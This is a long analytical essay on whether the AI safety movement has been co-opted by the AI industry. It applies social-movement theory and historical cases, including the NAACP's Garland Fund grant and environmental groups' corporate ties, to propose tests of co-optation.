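# Has AI Safety Been Co-opted by the AI Industry? A Comparison with Earlier Social Movements

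## What co-optation means and how to test for it

AI safety means both the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence and the people and organisations behind that effort. They worry most that developers will build systems more capable than people and then find that nobody can correct them or shut them down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few others were writing about this danger in the early 2000s at the small nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in work from 2011 and 2014, with first setting out a preventive agenda separate from building more capable AI. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark developed that agenda further in 2015, as did Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016.

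Amodei now runs Anthropic, which, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable models. These companies employ many AI safety researchers; the rest work in universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Some do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some test models for dangerous abilities, some lobby for laws, and a few protest outside company offices. Navaie uses "AI safety" more broadly, to mean preventing harm from AI systems throughout their life cycle. The argument about co-optation concerns the narrower group that worries about catastrophe.

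The term "co-optation" only makes sense if people were demanding something that the industry had reason to resist. Chemistry graduates often join chemical companies, for example, but we don't call this co-optation because chemistry as a field made no such demand. Much of AI safety looks like an ordinary research field too, with papers, conferences and rival methods, but many people in it did make such a demand. They held that companies should not build systems they cannot control, even if that means going slower or not building them at all. Around the research they also built what movements build, including donor networks, recruitment programmes, open letters and organisations that press governments and companies.

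The category of social movement is broad enough to include AI safety. *Social Movements*, a 1988 survey of the field by McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, counts public interest lobbies such as the Sierra Club as movements, along with revolutions and religious sects. It calls movements "politics by other means", and often the only politics available to groups without much power. AI safety fits that last part badly, since it had wealthy backers in the technology industry early on. But the survey also describes movements that grew with elite sponsorship, such as the environmental movement, which found some government agencies already sympathetic. Elite support therefore doesn't disqualify a movement, though it makes it harder to say when the movement stopped being an outsider.

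### The Weber-Michels account

The oldest sociological account of how movements become less radical goes back to Max Weber and Robert Michels, and it does not involve co-optation. Weber described how authority passes from an inspiring founder to rules and offices. Michels's *Political Parties* (1911) examined European socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. Michels reasoned that if even these parties, the most vocal in professing democracy, had come under the rule of a few leaders, any organisation might.

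The argument starts with a movement that has attracted members, money and some standing, and so has a base of support it can lose. Thousands of members cannot collect dues, edit a newspaper and run campaigns by meeting in a hall, so the movement hires full-time officials, and a bureaucracy replaces the founder's personal following. The officials soon know far more than the members about the finances, procedures and contacts, and they control what the members hear. The members could in principle vote them out but rarely have the information or the time. Michels thought this oligarchy was unavoidable: "Who says organization, says oligarchy." The last stage is accommodation, in which the movement's goals drift toward what the surrounding society will tolerate, because the officials' salaries and status depend on the organisation's survival and a real fight with the authorities would put that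 at risk.

This sequence can happen without an opponent offering anyone a job. An AI safety organisation could become cautious and procedural this way without taking any money from AI companies.

Michels explained why leaders become more moderate. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explained how ordinary staff lose sight of the aim while working hard and in good faith. An effective bureaucracy needs people who respond reliably and follow the rules strictly. These people come to treat the rules as absolute and no longer connect them to any purpose. They then adapt badly to cases that the rule-makers did not foresee, so the habits that make the organisation efficient in general make it inefficient in those cases. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral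 Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence, although he had spent that time on an American ship and at an American base.

Merton attributed "goal displacement" to the structure of officials' careers. Promotion by seniority, pensions and rising salaries reward officials who conform, and colleagues defend one another because their prospects are tied together. Later writers use the term more loosely, for any case in which an organisation's original aim is replaced by another. The new aim can be following a procedure, as with Balchen, or the organisation's own survival.

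The Townsend Movement is the classic case of an organisation replacing its original goal with its own survival. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California physician, proposed that the federal government pay every retired American over 60 a pension of $200 a month, and clubs formed across the country to demand it. Congress passed the more modest Social Security Act in 1935, and the movement faded over the following years, but the organisation continued. Messinger, who studied it in 1955, observed that a movement's organisations may stay intact long after the movement has lost its impetus, and that hardly anyone had examined how they adapt. The Townsend leaders kept the clubs going with social events and sales of branded goods such as vitamins. Members still had a reason to attend meetings, but it had less and less to do with pensions. Nobody had bought off the leaders, and no opponent gained much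 from the change.

By the 1960s sociologists had written several such studies, most of which described a decline into routine. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in *Social Movement Organizations* (1966) that this was only one of several possible outcomes. Depending on internal and external pressures, they argued, a social movement organisation (a formal body that pursues a movement's goals) may vanish, decline, grow, merge with another, split, or become more radical or more democratic. Much depends on the kind of organisation. One that demands a great deal of its members and recruits narrowly is better protected against pressure to become more moderate than one that anybody can join for a small fee.

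McAdam and colleagues credit the article with undermining the view that oligarchy is inevitable. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, had already described a well-known exception, an American printers' union that stayed democratic. If organisations can radicalise as well as moderate, then a safety movement that mostly moderated needs explaining, and the influence of its target might be the explanation.

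### Selznick and Gamson on co-optation

Philip Selznick gave co-optation its sociological meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the New Deal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in the American South. Powerful farm interests in the region were suspicious of the agency, so it brought them in by handing much of its agricultural programme to the land-grant colleges and their allies. Selznick defined co-optation as the absorption of new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. It can be formal, when outsiders receive seats and titles but little say, or informal, when the organisation quietly gives real power to those who could hurt it.

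In the Tennessee case, the farm interests changed the agency that had co-opted them, which is not what the everyday sense of the word suggests. They steered its programmes toward better-off farmers and drew it into their own political quarrels. Selznick's lasting worry was for the organisation that does the co-opting. According to *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015), he used a talk on the book's fiftieth anniversary to warn against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's positive goals. Newcomers can also come round to the organisation's view and leave its course unchanged. A company that hires its critics may tame them, but they may also change what it does, so evidence is needed to tell which happened in a given case.

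Most people now use "co-optation" in a narrower sense, to mean that the target of a movement takes in its people, language or methods without granting the change the movement sought. William Gamson made that sense precise in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. According to *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994), Gamson classified each group by whether its antagonists came to accept it as a "valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests" and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath. These two criteria give four possible outcomes.

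| | New advantages | No new advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Antagonist accepts the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Antagonist does not accept the group** | Preemption | Collapse |

In preemption, the least familiar of the four, the authorities grant some of what a group wants but refuse to deal with the group itself. The Townsend clubs are a plausible example. Older Americans got a pension and Francis Townsend had no part in designing it, although historians disagree about how much credit the clubs deserve for the pension. For AI safety, preemption would mean companies adopting safeguards that activists had called for while treating the activists as cranks.

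As Giugni points out, Gamson hardly used the fourfold table in his analysis. He mostly counted acceptance and new advantages separately. Successful groups tended to be more bureaucratic and centralised, to avoid splitting into factions, and to pursue a single issue. Groups that used force or other radical tactics also did better. These results are hard to reconcile with Michels and suggest that paid staff and written procedures help a challenger.

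Gamson published the full data, and several sociologists reanalysed them. Jack Goldstone found in 1980 that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, which depended instead on the timing of broad national crises. Other reanalyses, by Steedly and Foley in 1979 and by Frey and colleagues in 1992, upheld part of Gamson's picture and also found that groups were more successful when they did not try to remove or replace their opponents. The data are weak support for any rule about what works, because the sample was small and heavy with trade unions, and one group's success may have depended on another's. Goldstone's objection still applies to AI companies. When a company gives way shortly after a campaign, the cause may have been a scandal or a frightened government rather than the campaign.

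### Community mediation and the courts

Gamson's table records where a group ended up but not how it got there. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), by Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen, examines that process through community mediation in the United States, in which trained volunteers help neighbours, or a landlord and a tenant, settle a dispute themselves instead of taking it to a judge. The movement arose in the late 1970s among people who found the formal justice system expensive, slow and unresponsive to the needs of individuals and communities. They also valued social justice, volunteering, training local people, and local control over how a community handles its conflicts.

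Coy and Hedeen divide what followed into four stages, each with several steps. In the first, engagement, judges had crowded dockets and mediators had a method that could relieve them, so both sides had good reasons to work together. In the second, appropriation, court officials took up the language and techniques of mediation and started to treat it as one of their own services. In the third, assimilation, centres came to rely on the courts for referrals and money, and mediators worked inside court programmes to court standards. By the fourth, the movement's purpose had changed. A centre founded to give a neighbourhood control over its own quarrels now justified its budget by the number of cases it kept out of court.

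This could happen without any mediator selling out, because each step gave a struggling centre something it needed, and a director who turned down court referrals might have had no cases. The movement partly succeeded, since far more people could now mediate a dispute than in 1975, but the courts adopted its technique without most of its politics. This is why Coy and Hedeen describe co-optation as having degrees and dimensions, and why seeking a yes-or-no verdict on a whole movement is usually a mistake.

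They suggest that scholars of other movements may find all or part of the model useful, which is about as much as one case can support. They built the stages from the history of mediation, so that history cannot also be used to test them. The settings also differ, because an American court has no competitor, whereas frontier AI companies compete for researchers, customers and political favour, and a safety researcher who dislikes one company can threaten to join another.

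### The five tests

This literature yields five tests. Each is a question to ask about a movement at several dates, because a single observation cannot show whether the target absorbed the movement or the movement was never independent of it.

| Test | Counts for co-optation | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | Money comes from the target, or from people whose wealth rises with it, and work that would hurt the target goes unfunded | Donors are several and independent, or grantees have attacked a donor's interests and kept their grants |
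| Who employs? | Most experienced people work for the target, and those who leave cannot speak freely | People move in both directions, and staff inside can delay or stop a product |
| What do people work on? | Effort gathers on problems whose solution also improves the product | Work continues on questions with no commercial use, including whether to build the product |
| What are the stated goals? | Goals shrink to what the target already does, and promises weaken once they begin to bind | Goals hold, or change for reasons that people publish and defend, and the target keeps promises at a loss |
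| Who can still oppose the target at a cost to it? | Critics need the target's data, access or goodwill, and their objections cost it nothing | Groups have delayed a release, won a law, or cost the target staff or reputation |

Money is easy to trace, but on its own it is the weakest evidence of the five. McAdam and colleagues note that movement organisations often survive by raising money from rich supporters, so nearly every movement would fail a strict version of the test. Funding dependence means reliance on a few donors, so that their preferences shape what an organisation does. Showing it requires evidence of that influence, such as a project that lost its grant or a campaign nobody would fund. Research on donor influence looks for this kind of change.

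Merton observed of physics in the 1950s that a physicist does not ordinarily own a cyclotron, so to do research the physicist has to take a job in a bureaucracy that has one. Someone who wants to study the inner workings of the most capable AI models is in much the same position. Taking the job may therefore be weak evidence of a researcher's loyalties. Sociologists who study movements inside organisations also recognise that an employee can be an activist. A better test is whether the researcher can publish a finding that embarrasses the company or hold up a launch.

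The choice of research problems is the hardest item to interpret, because the same work can serve both safety and sales. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It is an alignment research method, but it also makes a chatbot much more pleasant to use. People in AI safety have argued for years about whether it also counts as capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI systems more capable, whatever its motive. A single dual-use project proves nothing, but it would be evidence of co-optation if the whole field shifted toward such projects while researchers left questions with no commercial value.

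A test of whether goals have changed can mislead if it starts from the wrong baseline. The Townsend clubs, for example, would look healthy if judged by attendance. The comparison therefore has to start with what people in AI safety asked for before the companies were listening, and then trace those demands into documents such as safety frameworks, in which companies publish the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires. Some goals will have changed through honest learning, since people who expected one kind of AI in 2010 and got another had good reason to revise their aims. That explanation is easier to credit when the change followed new evidence than when it followed a move to a new employer.

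Opposition deserves the most weight because it is the one thing on the list that a company cannot supply cheaply. A company can fund a movement, hire from it and borrow its vocabulary for a small part of its budget, but letting outsiders impose a delay is expensive. Steedly and Foley reanalyzed Gamson's groups and found that those willing to use sanctions tended to be more successful. Effective opposition also requires people who can check what a company claims about its own models, and there may be few of them. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is limited evidence, since one person coded only ten papers, but Navaie calculates that the true share of papers citing such checks is unlikely to exceed about 28%.

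### Why success can look like co-optation

Suppose a frontier AI company hires fifty safety researchers, adopts their vocabulary and invites their leaders to meetings. A movement would see all of this whether it was winning or being absorbed. In Gamson's terms, the company has accepted the group, which happens in both full response and co-optation. The two differ only in that full response also brings new advantages, which are slower to appear and much harder to measure.

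Part of the confusion comes from institutionalization, the process by which a movement gains permanent organisations, paid staff, routine methods and regular access to those in power. *Four Stages of Social Movements* (Christiansen, 2024) describes it as a normal phase for movements, which emerge, coalesce, bureaucratize and then decline. The decline can come from co-optation, success, repression, failure or absorption into the mainstream, so a movement may stop protesting because it got what it wanted.

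A company's concessions can overstate a safety movement's influence. If people inside the company gradually come to want only what it was going to do anyway, it will grant everything they ask, and they will appear to win every time. Concessions that also serve the company's interests are similarly weak evidence. A company that trains its chatbot to be polite and reliable meets a safety request, but it also improves its product, and it would probably have done so without the movement. Concessions that go against the company's interests are better evidence of influence, such as holding back a product while a competitor releases one, or supporting a law that binds the company itself.

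AI safety has a further difficulty that the mediators and the Townsend clubs did not, because it aims to prevent something. Navaie calls this an evidence-of-absence problem: researchers have to show, with very high confidence, that no unacceptable failure will occur, and a good record so far does not show that. The movement is hard to judge for the same reason. Older Americans could see whether a pension cheque arrived, but the public cannot distinguish a catastrophe that somebody averted from one that was never going to occur. Any verdict on what AI safety has won therefore rests on intermediate results such as safeguards, delays, laws and disclosures, and people who disagree about the danger will disagree about what these are worth.

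### Four rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the industry absorbed AI safety, meaning that companies took in the people and methods of an independent movement but did not meet its demands. If so, the movement should become less independent over time on most of the five tests, and it should soften its goals after receiving jobs and money from the industry. A second possibility is that AI safety changed the industry, much as the farm interests changed Selznick's agency. In that case, companies with many safety people should take costly steps that companies without them do not, and at least some of those steps should be traceable to particular people or campaigns.

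Both of these hypotheses assume that AI safety was once separate from the industry. A third is that it never was. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they were concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, and some had long belonged to the same small circles as its early critics. If this hypothesis is right, the tests should give much the same results for the field's beginning as they do for today. "Co-optation" would then be the wrong word, but AI safety would still not be an independent check on the industry.

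The remaining hypothesis is that AI safety became institutionalized in the ordinary way, as Michels would have expected of any movement that acquired paid staff and interests to protect. Some AI safety groups have never taken money from AI companies, and few of their staff have worked for one or hope to. If these groups have become as moderate and procedural as groups with close ties to the companies, the companies are probably not the cause. If they have kept the original demands while the others dropped them, the case for absorption is much stronger.

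## How donors redirected civil rights organisations

The best-documented case of funding dependence is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which activists founded in 1909. In its first two decades, the NAACP worked mainly against lynching and mob violence. It is now best known for its lawsuits against segregated schools, which led to the Supreme Court's decision in Brown v. Board of Education in 1954. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) attributes this change in focus to a donor, the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Both organisations kept their minutes and letters, so historians can follow parts of the negotiation almost day by day.

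Francis calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to influence a civil rights organisation's decisions. She expects capture to be most likely when an organisation is young and donors are scarce, or when its finances are shaky. The NAACP of the 1920s fits this description well.

### The campaign against lynching

The NAACP began its campaign against lynching in 1916. Its staff investigated killings and publicised them, believing that white Americans tolerated lynching largely because they knew so little about it. From 1921 they lobbied Congress for the Dyer bill, which would have made lynching a federal crime. It passed the House but failed in the Senate in late 1922. A few months later the NAACP won Moore v. Dempsey in the Supreme Court. An Arkansas court had condemned twelve Black men to death after a race massacre in 1919, and the justices held that a trial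 dominated by a mob violated the Constitution.

To measure the organisation's priorities, Francis read its board minutes from 1911 to 1940, eleven meetings a year, and counted mentions of racial violence, labour, education and voting. Racial violence was the most mentioned topic every year until 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply. The count dates the change well but doesn't establish its cause, since any board that has just won a large grant for school lawsuits will spend more time discussing schools.

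The NAACP relied mostly on its members' contributions. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported it and nobody had given it $1,000 or more, because wealthy donors thought it too radical. Five foundations, including Rockefeller and Carnegie, supported the National Urban League, a more business-friendly Black organisation. According to draft chapters of a history of the fund (Witt, 2020), the fight for the Dyer bill then left the NAACP in a financial crisis. The fund's gifts in 1923 came to about a tenth of the NAACP's annual budget.

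### What the Garland Fund offered and asked

In 1920 Charles Garland, a young man from Massachusetts, refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he objected to private wealth. Roger Baldwin, founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to take the money and give it to a board of radicals and liberals, which began work in 1922. Garland told the directors not to use conditions or promises to control their grantees. At first they simply answered applications, and the NAACP got what it asked for, $2,500 in October 1922 and $865.50 in January 1923, both for publicity against lynching.

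This changed in May 1929. Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, complained that it had no clear purpose and that its directors rarely voted for a project with enthusiasm. The board agreed to stop taking applications and to pay only for projects that its own members or committees sponsored. Francis regards this as the turning point, because the directors stopped choosing among other people's plans and began writing their own.

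James Weldon Johnson led the NAACP through the 1920s and was also the fund's only Black director. In 1924 he gave the fund five recommendations, with the campaign against lynching first, legal defence second and fairer school funding last. In October 1929 a committee of Johnson, Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett proposed spending about $300,000 on a legal campaign for equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work on lynching.

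Other directors objected to the cost, the reliance on courts and the weak connection with labour. Johnson asked Walter White, the NAACP's acting secretary, what the organisation was doing for Black workers. In his reply in January 1930, White listed Moore v. Dempsey first, included a study of lynching and left out education. Ernst then told White that the committee would ask for only $100,000 and that he wanted new cost estimates.

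On 8 March Ernst wrote to White, "I think your delay is prejudicing us considerably." White complained to Johnson that the fund already had the figures. Johnson guessed that Ernst wanted "legalistic" plans, and advised White to find out what Ernst had in mind but also to put forward the NAACP's own plans. White then asked Ernst what specifically he wanted. On 28 March White sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested", adding, "I have no pride of authorship."

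The final plan, which went to the board that May, covered lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, jury discrimination and housing. It contained no campaign against racial violence. The directors approved it six to five, and a joint committee with three members from the fund and two from the NAACP oversaw the money.

The stock market crash had by then reduced the fund's assets, and each funding cut narrowed the programme further. Nathan Margold, the lawyer the NAACP hired to plan the campaign, devoted most of his 1931 report to schools. In 1933 the committee asked for $20,000 to fight discrimination in schools and transport, and the board approved half. White protested that the fund was abandoning other issues. The following year Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's new full-time counsel, decided that $10,000 could not support two national campaigns and chose schools.

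### Other explanations for the turn to schools

Francis reads White's slow replies as quiet resistance, and thinks White gave in because he feared losing the money. The letters are good evidence that Ernst shaped the proposal, but weaker evidence that White was defending the lynching campaign, because the lawsuits he named to Johnson in March were about voting. White's January list fits Francis's reading better.

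Francis's main critic is the Yale legal historian John Fabian Witt, whose draft chapters suggest that the NAACP was already looking for a new priority. The NAACP counted 61 lynchings in 1922 and 28 in 1923, and by the middle of the decade the number was two-thirds lower than in 1920. Johnson gave the publicity campaign much of the credit. By 1926 the NAACP had decided not to spend all of the fund's anti-lynching money and had put the rest in a savings account. This is a problem for Francis's argument, since a donor can hardly have left the campaign short of money if some of it went unspent. But lynching still dominated the board's discussions for another five years, so the NAACP's leaders can't have thought the problem was solved.

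The NAACP's leaders also had their own reasons to care about schools. Johnson had been principal of a Black school in Florida. In 1915, seven years before the fund existed, he reported in a newspaper that Jacksonville planned to spend $800,000 on building white schools and $115,000 on Black ones, although half its school-age children were Black. Witt (2022), in *Garland’s Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, adds that Johnson and W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, *The Crisis*, saw education as a way to organise Black workers. Most unions in the American Federation of Labor excluded these workers, and employers used them to break strikes. Better schools might give them the standing to organise, and a court victory would bring state tax money into Black communities on a scale no small foundation could match.

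However, much of the evidence for this labour strategy comes from appeals to the fund, which had made clear by 1924 that it preferred labour and education. An NAACP leader who wanted its money had a reason to describe schools as a labour issue, whether or not they believed it. Goluboff (2025), in *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center*, recalls using Margold's report in earlier work largely as evidence that the NAACP had little interest in Black workers. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, reads the same report as a plan to use formal equality to gain power and resources.

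Margold also argued that suing for equal funding would require separate, expensive trials in hundreds of school districts, followed by endless disputes over enforcement. If the courts banned compulsory segregation instead, officials would find it harder to give white children more money than Black children. This argument explains why the NAACP attacked segregation itself, but not why it had put schools ahead of fighting violence.

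Witt once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the fund, and the 1929 rule did favour insiders such as Johnson. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), Witt prefers "mutual remaking", because Black and labour organisations in the fund's circle learned from each other. That may be true of the wider circle, but it plays down the inequality in this exchange. White had no other source for $100,000, while Ernst did not need White's approval.

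The evidence supports a narrower claim than Francis makes. The fund's money and Ernst's demands turned a secondary concern of the NAACP into a national legal campaign, and the resulting plan left out the issue that the NAACP's board discussed most. Whether the lynching campaign would otherwise have remained a priority is much less clear. Francis acknowledges that the NAACP kept seeking a federal law against lynching, with fewer resources.

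A temporary grant can also have a lasting effect. The fund paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000 and closed in 1941, yet the NAACP's lawyers kept fighting school segregation beyond 1954. They may have come to believe in the strategy, or they may have built up staff, expertise and precedents that made it hard to change course.

Brown was a real gain for the movement, which in Gamson's terms won new advantages. But donors can steer an organisation toward valuable goals, so we can't infer from Brown's importance who chose the school cases. Francis accepts that the decision transformed constitutional law, but she argues that the focus on schools drew effort away from criminal justice and the economic claims of Black workers. Desegregation also did harm that few people foresaw in 1930. Witt cites estimates that it displaced nearly 40,000 Black teachers and 2,250 Black principals in the 25 years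 after Brown.

The Garland Fund sympathised with the movement's cause. Its directors included socialists and Communists, and Garland thought the NAACP insufficiently radical. Baldwin and the Communist faction opposed the 1930 grant and preferred to support groups demanding self-determination for Black Southerners. The fund's sympathy did not prevent the movement from becoming dependent on its money, but this dependence was not co-optation by the movement's target.

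### Who received elite money in the 1960s

*Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, compared Black protest with foundation grants to the movement from the early 1950s to 1980. It extended the sociologist Doug McAdam's protest data, which he had drawn from newspaper reports. Most of the money came after local people, working through churches, colleges and their own organisations, had already produced a wave of protest. This timing is evidence against the idea, implied by some theories of professional activism, that rich patrons created the movement.

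The money went mainly to moderate organisations with professional staff. *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a sociology reading guide, sums up the finding by saying that elite money "did not fund the 'revolution'". Jenkins and Eckert called this effect channelling, in which patrons change a movement's overall shape by strengthening its professional part. Protest declined as funding grew, but this does not show that grants ended the protests, because in the same years Congress passed the major civil rights laws, the police and FBI harassed militants, and the movement split over Black Power.

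Herbert Haines looked at the same period from the moderates' side in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984). He studied the radical flank effect, the helpful or harmful effect that a movement's more extreme groups have on its moderate ones. Militants might frighten donors away from the whole movement or make moderates seem more worth supporting. Haines traced the outside income of seven major civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970, from the aftermath of the Montgomery bus boycott through the urban riots.

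He found that the effect on moderates' income was mostly positive. Their outside funding grew as other groups became more militant, and corporations, foundations and the federal government provided more of it in the later years. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), which both embraced Black Power, lost much of their white support. Radicals therefore seem to have helped their moderate rivals raise money.

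Haines's explanation is plausible but hard to separate from others. Riots, new laws, national prosperity and federal anti-poverty programmes all came within a few years of each other, and any of them could have increased donations to the Urban League. Data on seven organisations over fourteen years are too limited to separate these causes cleanly. The moderates' own persuasion is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since they had been making similar appeals for years with less success.

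### Three ways that donors shape a movement

Donors can change a movement by choosing whom to fund, without changing any organisation in it. If they fund lawyers but not organisers of sit-ins, the lawyers hire staff while the organisers struggle to pay rent, though both may still say what they believe. Jenkins and Eckert's results fit this mechanism well. To confirm it, a researcher would check that the successful applicants held their moderate views before they applied, and would compare them with the applicants donors rejected.

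Donors can also change what a grantee does. Evidence of this includes grant conditions, successive drafts of a proposal, and projects dropped during negotiations. The Garland Fund papers contain a small example. Du Bois complained in June 1930 that the grant gave nothing to *The Crisis*. White answered that his first draft had included money for the magazine, but that somebody had removed it when the proposal went to the fund's board. Francis also cites Robert Allen's 1969 study of the Ford Foundation, which concluded that the foundation's grants moved CORE from Black Power toward Black capitalism. A researcher would still have to ask whether Ford had changed the views of CORE's leaders or had picked leaders who already agreed with it.

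Donor influence is hardest to detect when grantees work out what a donor wants and adjust before anybody asks. Francis thinks Johnson did a little of this in 1924, when he ended his recommendations by proposing a study of school funding that would appeal to the directors' interest in education. Such adjustments leave no threat or refusal in the files, and both sides can honestly deny that the donor interfered. Evidence may appear in staff discussions of what will get funded, in different descriptions of one project for different donors, or in proposals that change soon after a donor announces new priorities.

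What an organisation does after a donor leaves can also help show whether the donor changed its priorities or chose it because it already held them. An organisation that changed its priorities to suit the donor should drift back toward its earlier ones when the money stops, unless the new work has by then acquired its own staff and supporters. One chosen for its existing views should keep them. The NAACP did not drift back, so its history after 1930 fits both Francis's account and Witt's. A comparison with similar organisations that had other sources of income would be more informative, but in 1930 there was no closely comparable organisation with a different donor.

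## Environmental groups and their corporate partners

Some American environmental groups have worked with, and even taken money from, the companies whose behaviour they were trying to change. Their history bears more directly on co-optation than that of the NAACP, whose funder, the Garland Fund, wanted it to win. It is also harder to judge, because groups in the same movement made opposite choices about the same companies.

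The environmental movement won its largest victories early, with the Clean Air Act in 1970, the Clean Water Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. Once these laws were in place and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) existed to enforce them, much of the useful work moved to Washington. In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) describes how the big groups hired scientists, lawyers and lobbyists, who wrote reports for the agency, sued when necessary and built relationships with congressional staff. When the Reagan administration tried to roll back the rules, the groups used the threat to recruit hundreds of thousands of supporters by mail. The move to Washington was ordinary institutionalization, and it helped protect what the movement had won.

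In the *Wall Street Journal* on 20 November 1986, Fred Krupp, the young head of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), described two earlier stages of environmentalism, one that conserved land and one that punished polluters, and announced a third that would work with business. The first big result was a law against acid rain. Krupp, the electricity executive Jim Rogers and the first Bush White House backed a "cap and trade" system, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. Congress adopted it in 1990. *The Sordid History of Congressional Acceptance and Rejection of Cap-and-Trade* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) gives the system's aim as a 50% cut in acid rain. Skocpol reports that emissions eventually fell far below the initial projections, at a lower cost than expected.

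### McDonald's and the foam box

EDF approached McDonald's in 1989. According to Resources for the Future's *Environmental advocacy prospects for the twenty first century*, EDF's staff saw little hope of getting federal regulators to tighten the rules for paper-making, so they went to a company that bought a great deal of packaging. The two formed a joint task force in 1990.

Neither EDF nor McDonald's gave up much in their agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages* reports that EDF would take no payment, McDonald's could not use EDF's name in its promotions, and the company did not promise to follow any advice. That October, McDonald's told EDF that it planned to expand foam recycling to all its restaurants. EDF's staff spent days arguing against the plan, because the company could not recycle the roughly 60% of packaging that left its restaurants, and paper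 wrapping would cut the bulk by 90%. On 1 November, McDonald's announced that it would drop the foam sandwich box.

The Environmental Defense Fund says that this and later changes eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging in ten years. It also estimates that McDonald's saved about $60 million in packaging costs. Both figures come from a partner with an interest in the result. Some people doubted at the time that paper was an improvement, and an article in the Los Angeles Times (1990) argued that it would make the solid waste problem worse.

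Other activists were furious that EDF got the credit. A Vermont group had started a campaign against the foam boxes in August 1987, and according to McSpotlight's *The McToxics Victory*, it spread to pickets of restaurants across the country. Children played a large part in the campaign, and Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *McDonalds Caves In to Pressure From Kids* complained that the press had credited the wrong people. Cities including Berkeley, Portland, Minneapolis and Newark had also banned foam food packaging, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ecologists Wooed McDonald's Quietly* suggested that the threat of more such laws helped persuade the company.

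The evidence supports giving both groups some credit. Kate Kellogg, reporting for the University of Michigan on a lecture about the alliance, wrote that the protests convinced McDonald's executives they had to deal with their waste. EDF then influenced which remedy they chose. EDF's bargaining position also depended on the protesters, in what looks like a helpful radical flank effect. A McDonald's vice president said that EDF's staff could tell the company how environmentalists would react. But the concession was narrow. According to CHEJ, which had coordinated the protests, McDonald's kept serving hot drinks in foam cups in the United States until 2012.

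### Money from retailers, gas drillers and foundations

EDF has kept its rule about payment, stating in *The power of partnerships*, "We accept no funding from our corporate partners." The same source describes the office EDF opened in 2007 near Walmart's headquarters in Arkansas. However, the rule does not cover a partner's owners. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (2013), a critic of Walmart, reported that EDF had received $66 million since 2005 from the Walton Family Foundation, which belongs to the retailer's founding family. In 2013, EDF and Conservation International together received almost 40% of the foundation's $93 million in environmental giving, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Here Are the Environmental Groups the Walton Family Is Showering With Cash*.

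The Waltons may have chosen EDF because it already agreed with them. Krupp had argued for working with business in 1986, almost twenty years before the grants began, so the size of the grants does not show that the money changed EDF. Even so, EDF would now lose a great deal if it attacked Walmart.

The Sierra Club's case is more embarrassing. In February 2012 Time's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* revealed gifts the Club had kept secret. A passage reprinted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012) put them at over $25 million between 2007 and 2010, mostly from Aubrey McClendon, chief executive of the gas driller Chesapeake Energy. In Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, Michael Brune, the Club's executive director, put the total at more than $26 million. The money paid for Beyond Coal, a campaign to stop new coal-fired power plants and close old ones.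 Gas competes with coal, and McClendon later described the gifts as part of a fight for market share.

Meanwhile the Club's national leaders were promoting gas as a "bridge" to renewable energy. Members in New York and Pennsylvania lived near the drilling and objected to fracking, which breaks up underground rock with high-pressure fluid to release gas. According to Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), an article from its New York chapter, the chapter called for a ban and learned that doing so broke national policy.

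According to Brune, the Club's board judged gas to be a useful, if imperfect, replacement for coal on the science of the time, and Chesapeake's gifts came from a shared interest in getting rid of coal. Time noted that many other large environmental groups also supported gas as a bridge fuel. This makes it less likely that the gifts created the Club's view, though they may have made it harder to abandon.

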